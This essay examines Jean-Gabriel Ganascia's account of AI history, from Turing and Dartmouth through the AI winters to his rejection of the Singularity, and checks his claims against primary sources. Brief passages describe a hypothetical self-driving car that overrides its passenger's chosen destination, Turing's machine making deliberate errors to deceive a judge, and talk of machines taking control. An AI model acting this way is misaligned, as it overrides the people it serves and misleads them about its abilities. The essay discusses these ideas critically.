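# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's history of artificial intelligence, from Turing and Dartmouth to the fear of superintelligence

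## Who is Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, and where does he tell the history of AI?

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (born 1955) is a French computer scientist and philosopher, and professor emeritus at Sorbonne University in Paris. He has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since about 1980 and has written a dozen books for the general public. He does not believe in the Singularity, the supposed future moment when machines surpass humans and human history changes course, and his criticism of it usually begins with the history of AI. He starts with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines and the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, then follows the field through decades of bold forecasts, disappointments and revivals.

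### Career

Ganascia trained as an engineer and a philosopher at about the same time. A biography published by Technology and Society lists mathematics, physics and a postgraduate diploma in theoretical acoustics. His CV on the website of the research project How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science? adds a master's degree in AI in 1980 and two philosophy degrees from the Sorbonne, in 1980 and 1981. He explained in La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* that analysing thought with machines let him combine the two interests. His military service gave him a more practical reason to turn to AI. His unit studied night-time surveillance images, and the work was so painstaking that he wondered whether a machine could do the recognising.

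Ganascia began his research in symbolic AI, the branch whose programs reason with explicit symbols and rules. According to Polytechnique Insights, his 1983 doctoral thesis was on knowledge-based systems and his 1987 state thesis was on symbolic learning. In 1988 he became a professor at Pierre and Marie Curie University, now part of Sorbonne University, where he later led a team on cognitive agents and symbolic machine learning at the computer science laboratory LIP6. The philosopher Daniel Andler, an early critic of the symbolic programme, recalls in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that he debated it with Ganascia and other French specialists in the years after 1984.

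So Ganascia tells part of this history as a participant who took one side in an old dispute. For the 1950s and 1960s he relies on documents like everybody else, which is a good reason to consult them directly.

Ganascia turned to ethics later, and partly by accident. In *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique*, published in the bulletin of the French computing society, he told Froidevaux (2016) that he had accepted an invitation to a 2002 conference on the ethics of science in Alexandria more for the trip than for the subject. At the time he thought that ethical problems concerned biologists, doctors, chemists and physicists, and that computer scientists worked only for the good of all. Preparing the talk changed his mind. He was also irritated by the "fausses peurs" (false fears) that computer scientists such as Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis were raising with what he considered extravagant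 statements. His dispute with people who predict machine supremacy therefore predates the deep learning boom of the 2010s.

In September 2016 he became chair of COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre. COMETS gives public opinions on general questions and has no power to decide individual cases; Ganascia told Froidevaux that its authority was purely moral. He held the post until 2021, according to his curriculum vitae and the member page of INSEIT, an international society for ethics and information technology. Some outdated biographical notes, including one attached to a 2024 interview, still present him as the committee's chairman. He now chairs the ethics committee of France Travail, the national employment agency.

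### The terms, and his position on the Singularity

Ganascia insists that "artificial intelligence" names a scientific discipline, and that nobody should speak of "an" artificial intelligence as though it were a creature. In testimony to French legislators in 2017, he argued that the indefinite article turns objects that run on AI techniques into beings with an intelligence of their own. *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) reproduces this testimony. The distinction matters because a discipline can succeed or fail at simulating memory or speech, but it cannot take over the world.

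Two ways of building programs have competed for most of AI's history. In symbolic AI, as a book review in La Vie des idées (2026) explains, engineers translate a solution that humans have already worked out into formal rules, and every step the machine takes corresponds to an identifiable instruction. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, for example in medical diagnosis. A neural network instead learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between its numerical units. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, underlies ChatGPT and its rivals.

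An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after promises are not met. Teaching slides from LRI, a computer science laboratory at Orsay, date a first winter to 1973–1980, whereas Ganascia's "dark years" begin in the mid-1960s.

Three further terms describe what machines might become, and journalists often use them interchangeably. Ganascia separated them in a 2024 interview, Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to perform the full range of human intellectual tasks. He describes it as a bet that because AI already mimics particular cognitive functions, it will one day mimic them all. Superintelligence, a term he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and AGI would lead to it. The Singularity is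 the turning point in history at which machines catch up with people. He says humanity might then disappear, submit to the machines, or merge with them by uploading human minds to computers. Under the name Gabriel Naëj, he has written a novel about mind uploading in which a young man's dead mother comes back in the body of a sex robot.

He is less careful with the Singularity's dates. In the same interview he said that early science fiction writers such as Vernor Vinge had predicted it for 2023, and that it had plainly not arrived. Vinge's 1993 essay did predict that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. But in a passage that the Blog de Paul Jorion quotes in French, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity itself came before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction may well fail, but that period had not ended in 2024.

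Ganascia thinks the Singularity is a myth. He calls the performance of current machines extraordinary, and he accepts that machines may come to outdo people at each cognitive ability taken separately. He denies that this would make them more intelligent than us, because they have no consciousness and no will of their own. They are autonomous only in the technical sense that they can act without a human in the loop, but always towards aims that humans have set. He told La Réserve Magazine that he does not believe in any sudden, dramatic moment when machines seize power, and that we have nothing to fear from the ancestral myth of the creature that turns against its creator. The danger he sees is political and comes from the companies and people who own the technology and answer to no electorate. In the 2024 interview, he named Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

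### Where he tells the history

Ganascia has been writing about AI for general readers since at least 1990, and his purpose has shifted. *L'âme-machine* ("the soul-machine"; Ganascia, 1990), a 279-page book published by Seuil in Paris, addressed what its subtitle calls the stakes of artificial intelligence. It appeared two decades before deep learning took off, so it cannot be a reply to the fears that deep learning has provoked. *L'Intelligence artificielle* (Ganascia, 1993) followed as a pocket-sized introduction of 126 pages in a paperback series.

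Ganascia (2017) asks in the subtitle of *Le mythe de la Singularité* whether we should fear artificial intelligence. The publisher presents the book as a short critical essay on whether machines will become cleverer and more powerful than us and push humanity to the margins, and whether people will achieve a kind of immortality by uploading their minds. It won the Roberval prize, according to SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, which also lists the history of AI among his fields of expertise. In a companion volume, *Intelligence artificielle : vers une domination programmée ?*, he challenges popular misconceptions. Its summary mentions the beliefs that AI reproduces the activity of the brain, that computers never make mistakes and that we will end up as their slaves.

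*L'I.A. expliquée aux humains* ("AI explained to humans"; Ganascia, 2024) is the most recent of these books, published by Seuil in September 2024 for readers with no background in the subject. According to the catalogue summary from a public library in Normandy, it starts with definitions and a long history, then explains how generative AI works and is used. The history now serves as preparation for the questions that worry people, which come at the end and include whether machines will overtake us, become conscious, destroy jobs or bring in a surveillance society.

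Summaries and catalogue entries give only an outline of the books. The best guides to Ganascia's argument in his own words are four shorter texts, all free to read in full.

The earliest is *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques* (Gras, 2014), a joint interview with Ganascia and the historian of religions Milad Doueihi for an online review of ideas. It is aimed at readers of the humanities and is where Ganascia says most about the origin of the term "artificial intelligence". He also complains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil misuses history by claiming merely to repeat the mathematician John von Neumann's argument about exponential technical progress. Ganascia objects that von Neumann was saying something else, and that exponential growth in what technology can do does not entail that technology can overtake man.

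Ganascia also told this history on 19 January 2017, at a public hearing of the French parliament's office for science and technology. His talk, "Naissance et renaissances de l'intelligence artificielle" (birth and rebirths of artificial intelligence), was addressed to deputies and senators preparing a report, and he used the history as a brief introduction to the issues that concerned them. Much of the talk is about how AI affects the core functions of the state: courts, money, policing and defence.

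Ganascia's third text, "Between myth and reality", reached the widest public. The three-page article opens the main dossier of *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a special issue of the UNESCO Courier, which appears in nine languages. It divides the history of AI into six stages and ends by denying that machines threaten humanity's existence. It is the clearest single statement of his version because it is so compact. The last of the four texts, the 2024 interview with Visionary Marketing, a site for people in digital marketing, is the only one from after the release of ChatGPT.

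Ganascia's recorded talks add less. ICP, the Catholic university in Paris, offers replays of a lecture series he presented on digital technology (its page misprints his first name as Jean-Noël). The music research institute Ircam has a short video of him with its *Debate: Towards a Humanized A.I.?*, about what became of the predictions that machines would take over. The event closest to the subject was a public round table on 10 March 2022 with two other French computer scientists, Jean-François Perrot and Gérard Sabah. IRIF (2022), a Paris computing laboratory, announced it as a discussion of where, when and how artificial intelligence started.

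### The long prehistory, and Pascal's remark

The 2024 book begins nearly four thousand years before Dartmouth, in Babylon, with the first algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for solving a problem. It then covers the automata of Greece, which were self-moving machines, and Blaise Pascal's arithmetical machine, a geared calculator from seventeenth-century Europe. AI proper appears in the mid-twentieth century, following cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

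Ganascia starts his history of AI at different points. For the legislators in 2017, he began with Leibniz because he was tracing the idea of a machine that reasons. He then turned to the nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons, who used George Boole's algebra of logic to build a kind of mechanical piano that drew inferences automatically. In the 2014 interview, he named Hippolyte Taine as the forerunner, who proposed in *De l'intelligence* to study intelligence scientifically, free of philosophers' prejudices. (The interview dates the book to 1892, but it first came out in 1870.) The UNESCO article opens in 1956 and gives no technical prehistory.

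It does mention one older ancestor, the golem of Jewish folklore, but as an ancestor of the fear of superintelligence. Ganascia consistently traces the science to calculating machines and logic, and the Singularity to golems and rebellious creatures. This division is persuasive as intellectual history, but it proves rather little about the future, because a worry with mythical origins can still be correct.

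In the 2024 interview, Ganascia quotes what Pascal wrote about his calculator in the *Pensées*, the notes published after his death. Pascal observed that the arithmetical machine produces effects that "approach nearer to thought than all the actions of animals", but that it does nothing that would let us attribute a will to it, as we do to animals. Ganascia says the same is true of computers, which calculate and now do much else that resembles thinking, but do not want anything.

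To show what it would look like for a machine to want something, he imagines a self-driving car whose passenger asks to go to the beach. The car refuses because of the sand and drives to a cinema instead, because the car parks there are very clean. He says such a machine would be a disaster and fortunately does not exist.

Pascal's remark suits Ganascia's purpose because someone who rests the case on will can concede chess, Go, translation and fluent prose without weakening it, and Ganascia does concede most of them. But Pascal was reporting on one machine. He wrote that it *does* nothing to suggest a will, which is an observation about behaviour that has to be made again for each new machine. Ganascia turns it into a general truth about computers. In the same interview, he also accepts that people properly talk about machines as if they had beliefs, as when someone says that a phone's assistant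 is mistaken. If a machine ever behaved like the car in his example, he would need to say why talk of aims is any different.

The last event Ganascia covers before AI itself is the publication in 1943 of two papers that he treats as founding documents of cybernetics. One dealt with feedback. In the other, Warren McCulloch and the very young mathematician Walter Pitts described networks of simplified artificial neurons. Ganascia told the legislators that such a network, made of very simple automata connected in three layers, can carry out any logical function. This result established a parallel between the brain, as people then understood it, and something an engineer could build. But it left open how to set the connections. Setting them by hand was extremely tedious, and he said researchers spent the next sixty or seventy years getting machines to learn them.

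## What does he say Turing and the Dartmouth founders set out to do?

Seven years after McCulloch and Pitts described their artificial neurons, Turing (1950) took up the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and did not want to settle the meaning of "think" by opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a game.

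### The imitation game and the forecast

In the imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with two players in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing first described the game with a man and a woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will be wrong as often as before. The judge may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is off by a hundred. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

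Turing admitted that failing the test would not prove that a machine can't think. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it would lose the game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well.

Turing expected such a machine in about fifty years. It would store about 10^9 binary digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and after five minutes of questions an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. This is a lower standard than people often suppose, because the machine need only fool the judge in three games out of ten, while a judge who tossed a coin would be wrong in half of them. No program had met it by 2000. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of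 machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He presented all this as conjecture and said he had no very convincing positive arguments for it.

Ganascia says little about the test itself. Turing does not appear in the six stages he describes in his article in The UNESCO Courier. In the 2017 testimony that de Ganay and Gillot reproduce, he mentions the test as the start of a line of conversational programs that runs through Joseph Weizenbaum's work in the 1960s to Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. In 2024 he discussed another part of the paper, where Turing answers the objection that a machine cannot create anything.

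That objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing thought a better version was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. He thought people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, a fallacy to which he considered philosophers and mathematicians especially prone.

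Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that creation, for Turing, means producing something that takes us by surprise, and that Turing said he could easily devise a program of a few lines whose behaviour nobody could anticipate. This combines two separate passages. Turing described the short program in his reply to a different objection, that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He had already written the program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage. Given any sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its output for new numbers from its earlier output. He wanted to show that people can fail to find the laws behind a behaviour even when those laws exist. He also did not define creation as surprise. He expected his critic to say that the creative act belonged to the person who felt surprised,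 and he did not pursue that dispute.

None of this damages Ganascia's argument much, because he cites Turing to concede that machines can create. He gives as an early example the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, a piece of music that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson composed with a computer. He does not accept that machines can have a will. But Turing's program is less reassuring than Ganascia makes it sound. If a few lines of code can behave unpredictably, a machine with no will can still do things that its makers did not foresee. Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

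### Did Turing work on artificial intelligence?

In his 2014 interview with Gras, Ganascia said that Turing, von Neumann, Shannon and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worked on intelligence but not on artificial intelligence. Turing was asking, as a mathematician, what it means for a machine to think. Wiener had a political project, a kind of theory of government. Artificial intelligence, he said, was in one way less ambitious than cybernetics, because its founders only wanted to examine certain aspects of intelligence and were not looking for general laws.

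This is right about the name, since nobody had yet founded a field called artificial intelligence, but it describes the work poorly. Shannon signed the Dartmouth proposal, as Ganascia himself says a few lines earlier. And Turing's paper is much more practical than an analysis of the word "think". He estimated that about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write the necessary program by hand, then looked for a quicker method. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. He had tried this with one simple machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox to count the experiment a success.

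Turing also hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and in 1951 he spoke of machines taking control. This is at least as ambitious as anything in the Dartmouth proposal. In a short memoir, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth project, credited Turing with first proposing, in his 1950 paper, the use of stored-program computers for AI.

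### The Dartmouth proposal

McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth in 1955, drafted the plan with three others. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped to design its 701 computer. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had founded the statistical theory of information. On 31 August 1955, the four asked for ten men and two months in the summer of 1956 in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955).

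They estimated the cost at $13,500, mostly for salaries, travel and rent, and applied to the Rockefeller Foundation. McCarthy recalled in 1987 that the foundation gave them $7,500. In the 2014 interview, Ganascia mistakenly names the National Science Foundation instead.

The Dartmouth founders based their proposed study on what both they and Ganascia call a conjecture, that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence can in ...". They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in at least one of these areas in a summer.

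Seven topics follow. Some are technical, such as how to measure the difficulty of a calculation, or how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. Others are bolder. Under "self-improvement", the proposers wrote that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself, and that the schemes already suggested for this deserved further study. Under "randomness and creativity", they guessed that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by some randomness guided by intuition, an idea they called attractive but "clearly incomplete". They thought existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw the main obstacle as people's inability to write programs that made full use of those computers.

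The summer workshop produced little. Most of the participants came for short periods that did not all overlap, and McCarthy remembered no real joint work. Only Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, whose program proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers, had results from running programs. At a fiftieth-anniversary panel, transcribed by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, McCarthy said that the workshop's symbolic role in establishing the field had mattered more than its results, and that he had not expected this.

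### Ganascia's two senses of "artificial intelligence"

Ganascia sees the Dartmouth proposal as a great scientific event. In 2017 he told French legislators that it was the equivalent of Galileo's declaration that nature is written in mathematical language. The Dartmouth founders declared that the mind could be taken apart and simulated on a machine. Ganascia then divided the mind into five functions, following the usual practice in cognitive science: perception, memory and learning, reasoning, expression, and action. According to the transcript, he said the founders thought each feature of intelligence could be described so *simply* that a machine could simulate it. They wrote "precisely", which is a weaker demand, since a precise description may be very long.

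From this he derives two senses of the term. In the first, which he accepts, artificial intelligence is the discipline that simulates the faculties of intelligence one at a time to study them. In the second, it is an artificial being that has intelligence and therefore competes with us. In his UNESCO article, he attributes the second sense to a misunderstanding and to imagination and science fiction. He had told Gras in 2014 that the founders meant to study intelligence "avec les moyens de l'artificiel" (by artificial means), not to reproduce it, but that the general public very quickly took them to be reconstructing it.

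Ganascia acknowledges that the founders had a part in the confusion. He told Gras that the field took shape as both a scientific project and a fiction, citing Minsky's passion for science fiction and a short story McCarthy wrote. In the UNESCO article, he suggests that the field's name was "probably first coined to create a striking impact".

McCarthy's memoir supports part of this. He and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers, and Shannon had wanted a modest title that didn't suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, so when he named the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He did choose the name for its boldness, but he wanted it to be bold about the aim. He added that the field eventually accepted the importance of expressing its long-term goal in its name, though Newell and Simon went on calling their work "complex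 information processing" for some years. McCarthy was writing from memory three decades later, as he says, but his account is more specific than Ganascia's, which is hedged with "probably".

### Was the general mind a later misunderstanding?

The proposal offers real support for Ganascia's reading. It divided the problem into aspects and promised progress on only one or more of them. Shannon planned to match simple brain models to simple environments and work up "through a series of easy stages". Rochester's work is a clear example of studying intelligence by artificial means. He had been simulating networks of neurons on IBM's computers to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts, and his first experiments had led to a revision of the theory.

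But the same documents also show that the founders wanted to build something. Rochester's question for the summer was how to make a machine that would solve problems in original ways. Minsky hoped for a machine that would form an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions inside the model before acting. Nobody in the proposal treats these machines as instruments for understanding people or suggests that the aspects of intelligence should be kept separate once machines can simulate them. Ganascia's evidence is inconsistent here as well. In the 2014 interview he reports the founders' "definition" of artificial intelligence, then later praises the discipline for having been born without needing to define its term. The definition that McCarthy sent round after the workshop, with a list of interested people, was about construction. It described the problem as making a machine behave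 in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

McCarthy's later statements go much further. In a 1978 draft for Collier's Encyclopedia, he wrote that the field's ultimate goal was to understand intelligence well enough to make computers more intelligent than people. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) again named machines more capable than humans as the goal, though probably a distant one. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) wrote that "all the early workers in AI took human level as the goal", and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims emerged only in the 1970s, a change he regretted. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress had led many people to redefine the field mistakenly, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI.

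The philosopher Daniel Andler tells the story in much the same order as McCarthy. He and Mehdi Khamassi (2025) argue in *IA, quo vadis ?* that the founders wanted a computer system with intelligence in the full sense, and that researchers then made three retreats. Researchers first set aside consciousness, emotion and everything else that seems to need an inner life. That meant giving up on a synthetic version of human intelligence. Finally, they divided the work into separate tasks with one program for each, and so abandoned the hope behind Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, an early program meant to handle a wide variety of problems. On this account, Ganascia has mistaken the third retreat for the original plan.

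I think this is too strong, because the division into aspects was already there in 1955. But the division was a way of working, and McCarthy, at least, wanted the work to lead to a general machine. He was not a neutral witness, since by 1978 he had colleagues with narrower aims to argue against. Shannon seems to have been more cautious from the beginning. Even so, people who thought AI researchers hoped to build a machine as intelligent as a person were right about the field's principal founder.

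This creates a problem for Ganascia's verdict on the founding conjecture. He wrote in 2018 that more than sixty years of work had neither disproved nor irrefutably proved it, and that it remained "open and full of potential". That is fair, because failing to simulate a faculty doesn't rule out finding a better description of it later, and simulating one faculty doesn't prove that the others can be simulated. Some of the evidence since then favours the conjecture, including evidence Ganascia accepts. He remarked in 2024 that people used to think language was a matter of grammar, syntax and vocabulary, and were now finding that a few probabilities could reproduce it. Yet in the same interview he rejected the bet on AGI. The conjecture says that simulating every cognitive function is possible in principle. He can doubt that anyone will manage it, but he cannot call the conjecture an open scientific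 question and also dismiss AGI as science fiction.

He offers two arguments for keeping them apart. The first is that intelligence cannot be general because it differs from person to person, as brain imaging and the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences suggest. But although people differ in which tasks they do well, a machine that could do all of those tasks would still be general in the sense that matters here. His other argument, about consciousness and will, has more support in the documents of 1955, since the proposers did not promise a conscious machine. Minsky did want to train a machine to show "goal-seeking" behaviour, but its trainers would supply the criterion of success.

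## How does he explain the cycles of promise and disappointment?

According to Ganascia, early successes made AI researchers reckless, slow progress discredited them, and new techniques revived the field. His 2018 article in The UNESCO Courier divides this history into six stages, which he calls the time of the prophets; the dark years; semantic AI; neo-connectionism and machine learning; the move from AI to human-machine interfaces; and the renaissance of AI. This is a reasonable outline for a three-page article, but his evidence for the first downturn contains several mistakes, and he doesn't mention the second.

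### The time of the prophets

The best-known early programs worked by heuristic search, trial and error guided by rules of thumb. The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Ganascia says that researchers, euphoric over such successes, let their imaginations run free and made reckless pronouncements. His one example is Simon's 1958 declaration that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years.

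Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, were publishing a speech that Simon had given to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It contained four forecasts, all for the next ten years:

- A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out of the competition.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
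- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what such programs are like.

Simon also told his audience that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Ganascia doesn't quote this passage, in which Simon describes much more than the simulation of one faculty at a time.

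### The dark years and the child who won at chess

Ganascia's second stage begins in the mid-1960s, when progress seemed slow. He names no new technique for this stage. The first of his two pieces of evidence for the slow progress is that a ten-year-old beat a computer at chess in 1965.

The story appears in the paper Dreyfus wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The game took place in October 1960, but Ganascia seems to have given it the date of the paper, 1965.

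The five years matter because they put the defeat in the middle of the time of the prophets. In 1959, Norbert Wiener had told a meeting of philosophers that chess programs could answer a master's moves with textbook replies until some point in the middle game. The program's poor play didn't stop such claims, and Dreyfus complains that its makers kept quiet about how badly it played. The defeat can't have started the dark years, although Dreyfus's publicity for it may have contributed to them. The story has kept changing since then. In *Artificial intelligence: between science and the market*, Vayre (2022) has Dreyfus claiming that a six-year-old could beat any chess program.

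### What the translation report found

Ganascia's second piece of evidence is a 1966 report, but he wrongly says that the US Senate commissioned it and that it described the "intrinsic limitations" of machine translation.

ALPAC, an advisory committee of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote *Language and Machines* (1966). The director of the National Science Foundation had asked for the committee in October 1963 on behalf of the foundation, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency. All three had supported research on automatic translation for about a decade and wanted to know whether to continue.

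The committee based its answer mostly on quality and cost. It wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project still needed people to correct the output, which made it slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. The government also had more translators available than it could use.

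None of this shows an intrinsic limit. ALPAC quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, as convinced that fully automatic translation would someday be feasible and economical. Yngve had also written of a "semantic barrier", meaning that machines would translate adequately only once they could understand the text. This is the closest the report comes to Ganascia's description, but Yngve called the task very difficult, not impossible. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, then recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research on language with computers.

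In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and convinced other scientists that the whole effort was hopeless. But he also warns against exaggerating its effect. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, three other university projects had already closed, and groups in Detroit and Texas carried on into the 1970s.

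The 1966 verdict also concerned only translation. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) treats 1966 as an early warning and dates the first winter from the early 1970s. It reports that between 1964 and 1974, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research money from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The leading laboratories therefore did well for much of Ganascia's dark decade. He could reply that he wrote only of "bad press", which is compatible with full budgets. But then his dark years are not an AI winter, so the two sets of dates don't conflict.

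### From semantic AI to the renaissance

The third stage, semantic AI, took up the problem Yngve had identified. Researchers studied memory and understanding and tried to simulate them, and looked for ways to represent knowledge in a machine. In his interview with Gras, Ganascia said that the engineers and mathematicians of the first decade had used approaches that were bound to fail, and that people realised this in the mid-1960s. Researchers such as Roger Schank, who worked on how people understand everyday stories, wanted to go further.

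Expert systems came out of this work. A typical one combined a long list of rules, such as "if there is fever, look for infection", with an inference engine that decided when to apply them. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, had 600 rules. Ganascia says that expert systems raised enormous hopes in the early 1980s, but he doesn't say what became of those hopes. His next stage begins with "technical improvements".

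In fact the market for expert systems collapsed. Cardon and colleagues describe systems that had become extremely complex but did very little outside narrow fields. Their makers also sold expensive specialised computers just as cheap personal computers were becoming popular, and many went bankrupt. Even XCON, a successful system that configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, cost the company over $2 million a year to maintain, according to Vayre. By the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". Ganascia had worked on expert systems himself, so his omission of the collapse is surprising, even in a short article.

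Ganascia calls the fourth stage neo-connectionism because researchers returned to neural networks, also called connectionist systems. The new technique was to have machines learn from experience, and he mentions fingerprint identification and speech recognition among its uses. The most important algorithm was backpropagation, which Rumelhart and his co-authors made widely known in 1986. After the network produces an answer, the algorithm measures the error and works backwards through the layers to adjust the strength of each connection. Yann LeCun soon used backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

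The article leaves out the disappointment that followed. Cardon and colleagues write that from 1995 to 2007, conferences rejected papers on neural networks, institutional support became very rare, and a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on small datasets. One researcher told them that nobody in his laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun, who was a visiting professor there.

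In Ganascia's fifth stage, which starts in the late 1990s, researchers combined AI with robotics and interfaces to make chatbots and other agents that seem to have emotions. He names no great forecast, no downturn and nothing in particular that ends the stage, so it is a period of research rather than part of a cycle of promise and disappointment.

The sixth stage, the renaissance, began in 2010. Ganascia attributes it to faster machines, huge quantities of data and deep learning, and lists speech recognition, image recognition and self-driving cars among the results. The decisive event came in 2012, at a contest to classify pictures into 1,000 categories. A researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that the best conventional programs had error rates of about 27%, and that a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group got down to 17%. When somebody asked whether the network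 differed fundamentally from the models of the 1980s, LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, but the method, which experts had dismissed twice, had needed more data and computing power.

### Two winters, and two other explanations

Histories of AI usually describe two winters. The first followed the failures of the 1960s and included the Lighthill report of 1973, a very critical review that helped persuade the British government to stop funding AI. The second followed the boom in expert systems. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, dates that boom to 1980–1987 and says cuts to research budgets in the United States and Japan ended it. Inria Learning Lab, which makes courses for France's national computing institute, says the second winter lasted about ten years.

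Ganascia describes one dark period and leaves out the Lighthill report and the second AI winter. These omissions make the history after 1975 look like steady progress, although two different communities saw their work fail or fall out of favour. They weaken his case more than they help it, because the excessive promises of the 1980s would support his view that AI researchers habitually promise too much.

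Cardon and colleagues see the whole history of AI as a contest between symbolic AI and neural networks. They find this contest in both citation counts and participants' memories. Neural networks lead in the 1940s and 1950s, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again after that. Both sides overpromised. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simplified, single-layer version couldn't compute "exclusive or", a basic function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Neural network research lost funding, although networks with more layers can compute it.

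This account explains why a workable idea could be neglected for decades, which Ganascia's list of stages does not. The people who controlled money and computers in the 1960s had chosen the other approach. Ganascia presents neural networks as one stage in a single discipline, which hides the fact that their success was a defeat for the tradition he was trained in.

Vayre instead explains the cycles by the need for money. Early AI research required extremely expensive computers, so researchers made promises to win over the military and industry. When they failed, some promised more to avoid losing face. On this account, Simon and Newell, who were consultants to RAND, made their 1957 forecasts to attract investors, and knew as scientists that the forecasts weren't true.

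That last claim is doubtful. Simon had no investors to impress in a private email exchange about the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon 1998), yet he wrote that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in an equivalent position. He may have been defending his reputation, but he sounds as if he had believed them. Vayre's general point still holds, because researchers can be sincere while sponsors reward the most optimistic of them. It also explains why a missed deadline did so much harm, since the sponsors had been paying for results.

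### Were the promises false or only late?

Ganascia calls the early forecasts reckless. Later in the same article he reports that a program defeated the reigning world chess champion in 1997, but he doesn't connect this with Simon's chess forecast, which came true about thirty years late.

The forecast about a theorem took longer to come true. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. If a less important theorem counts, the forecast came true in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s.

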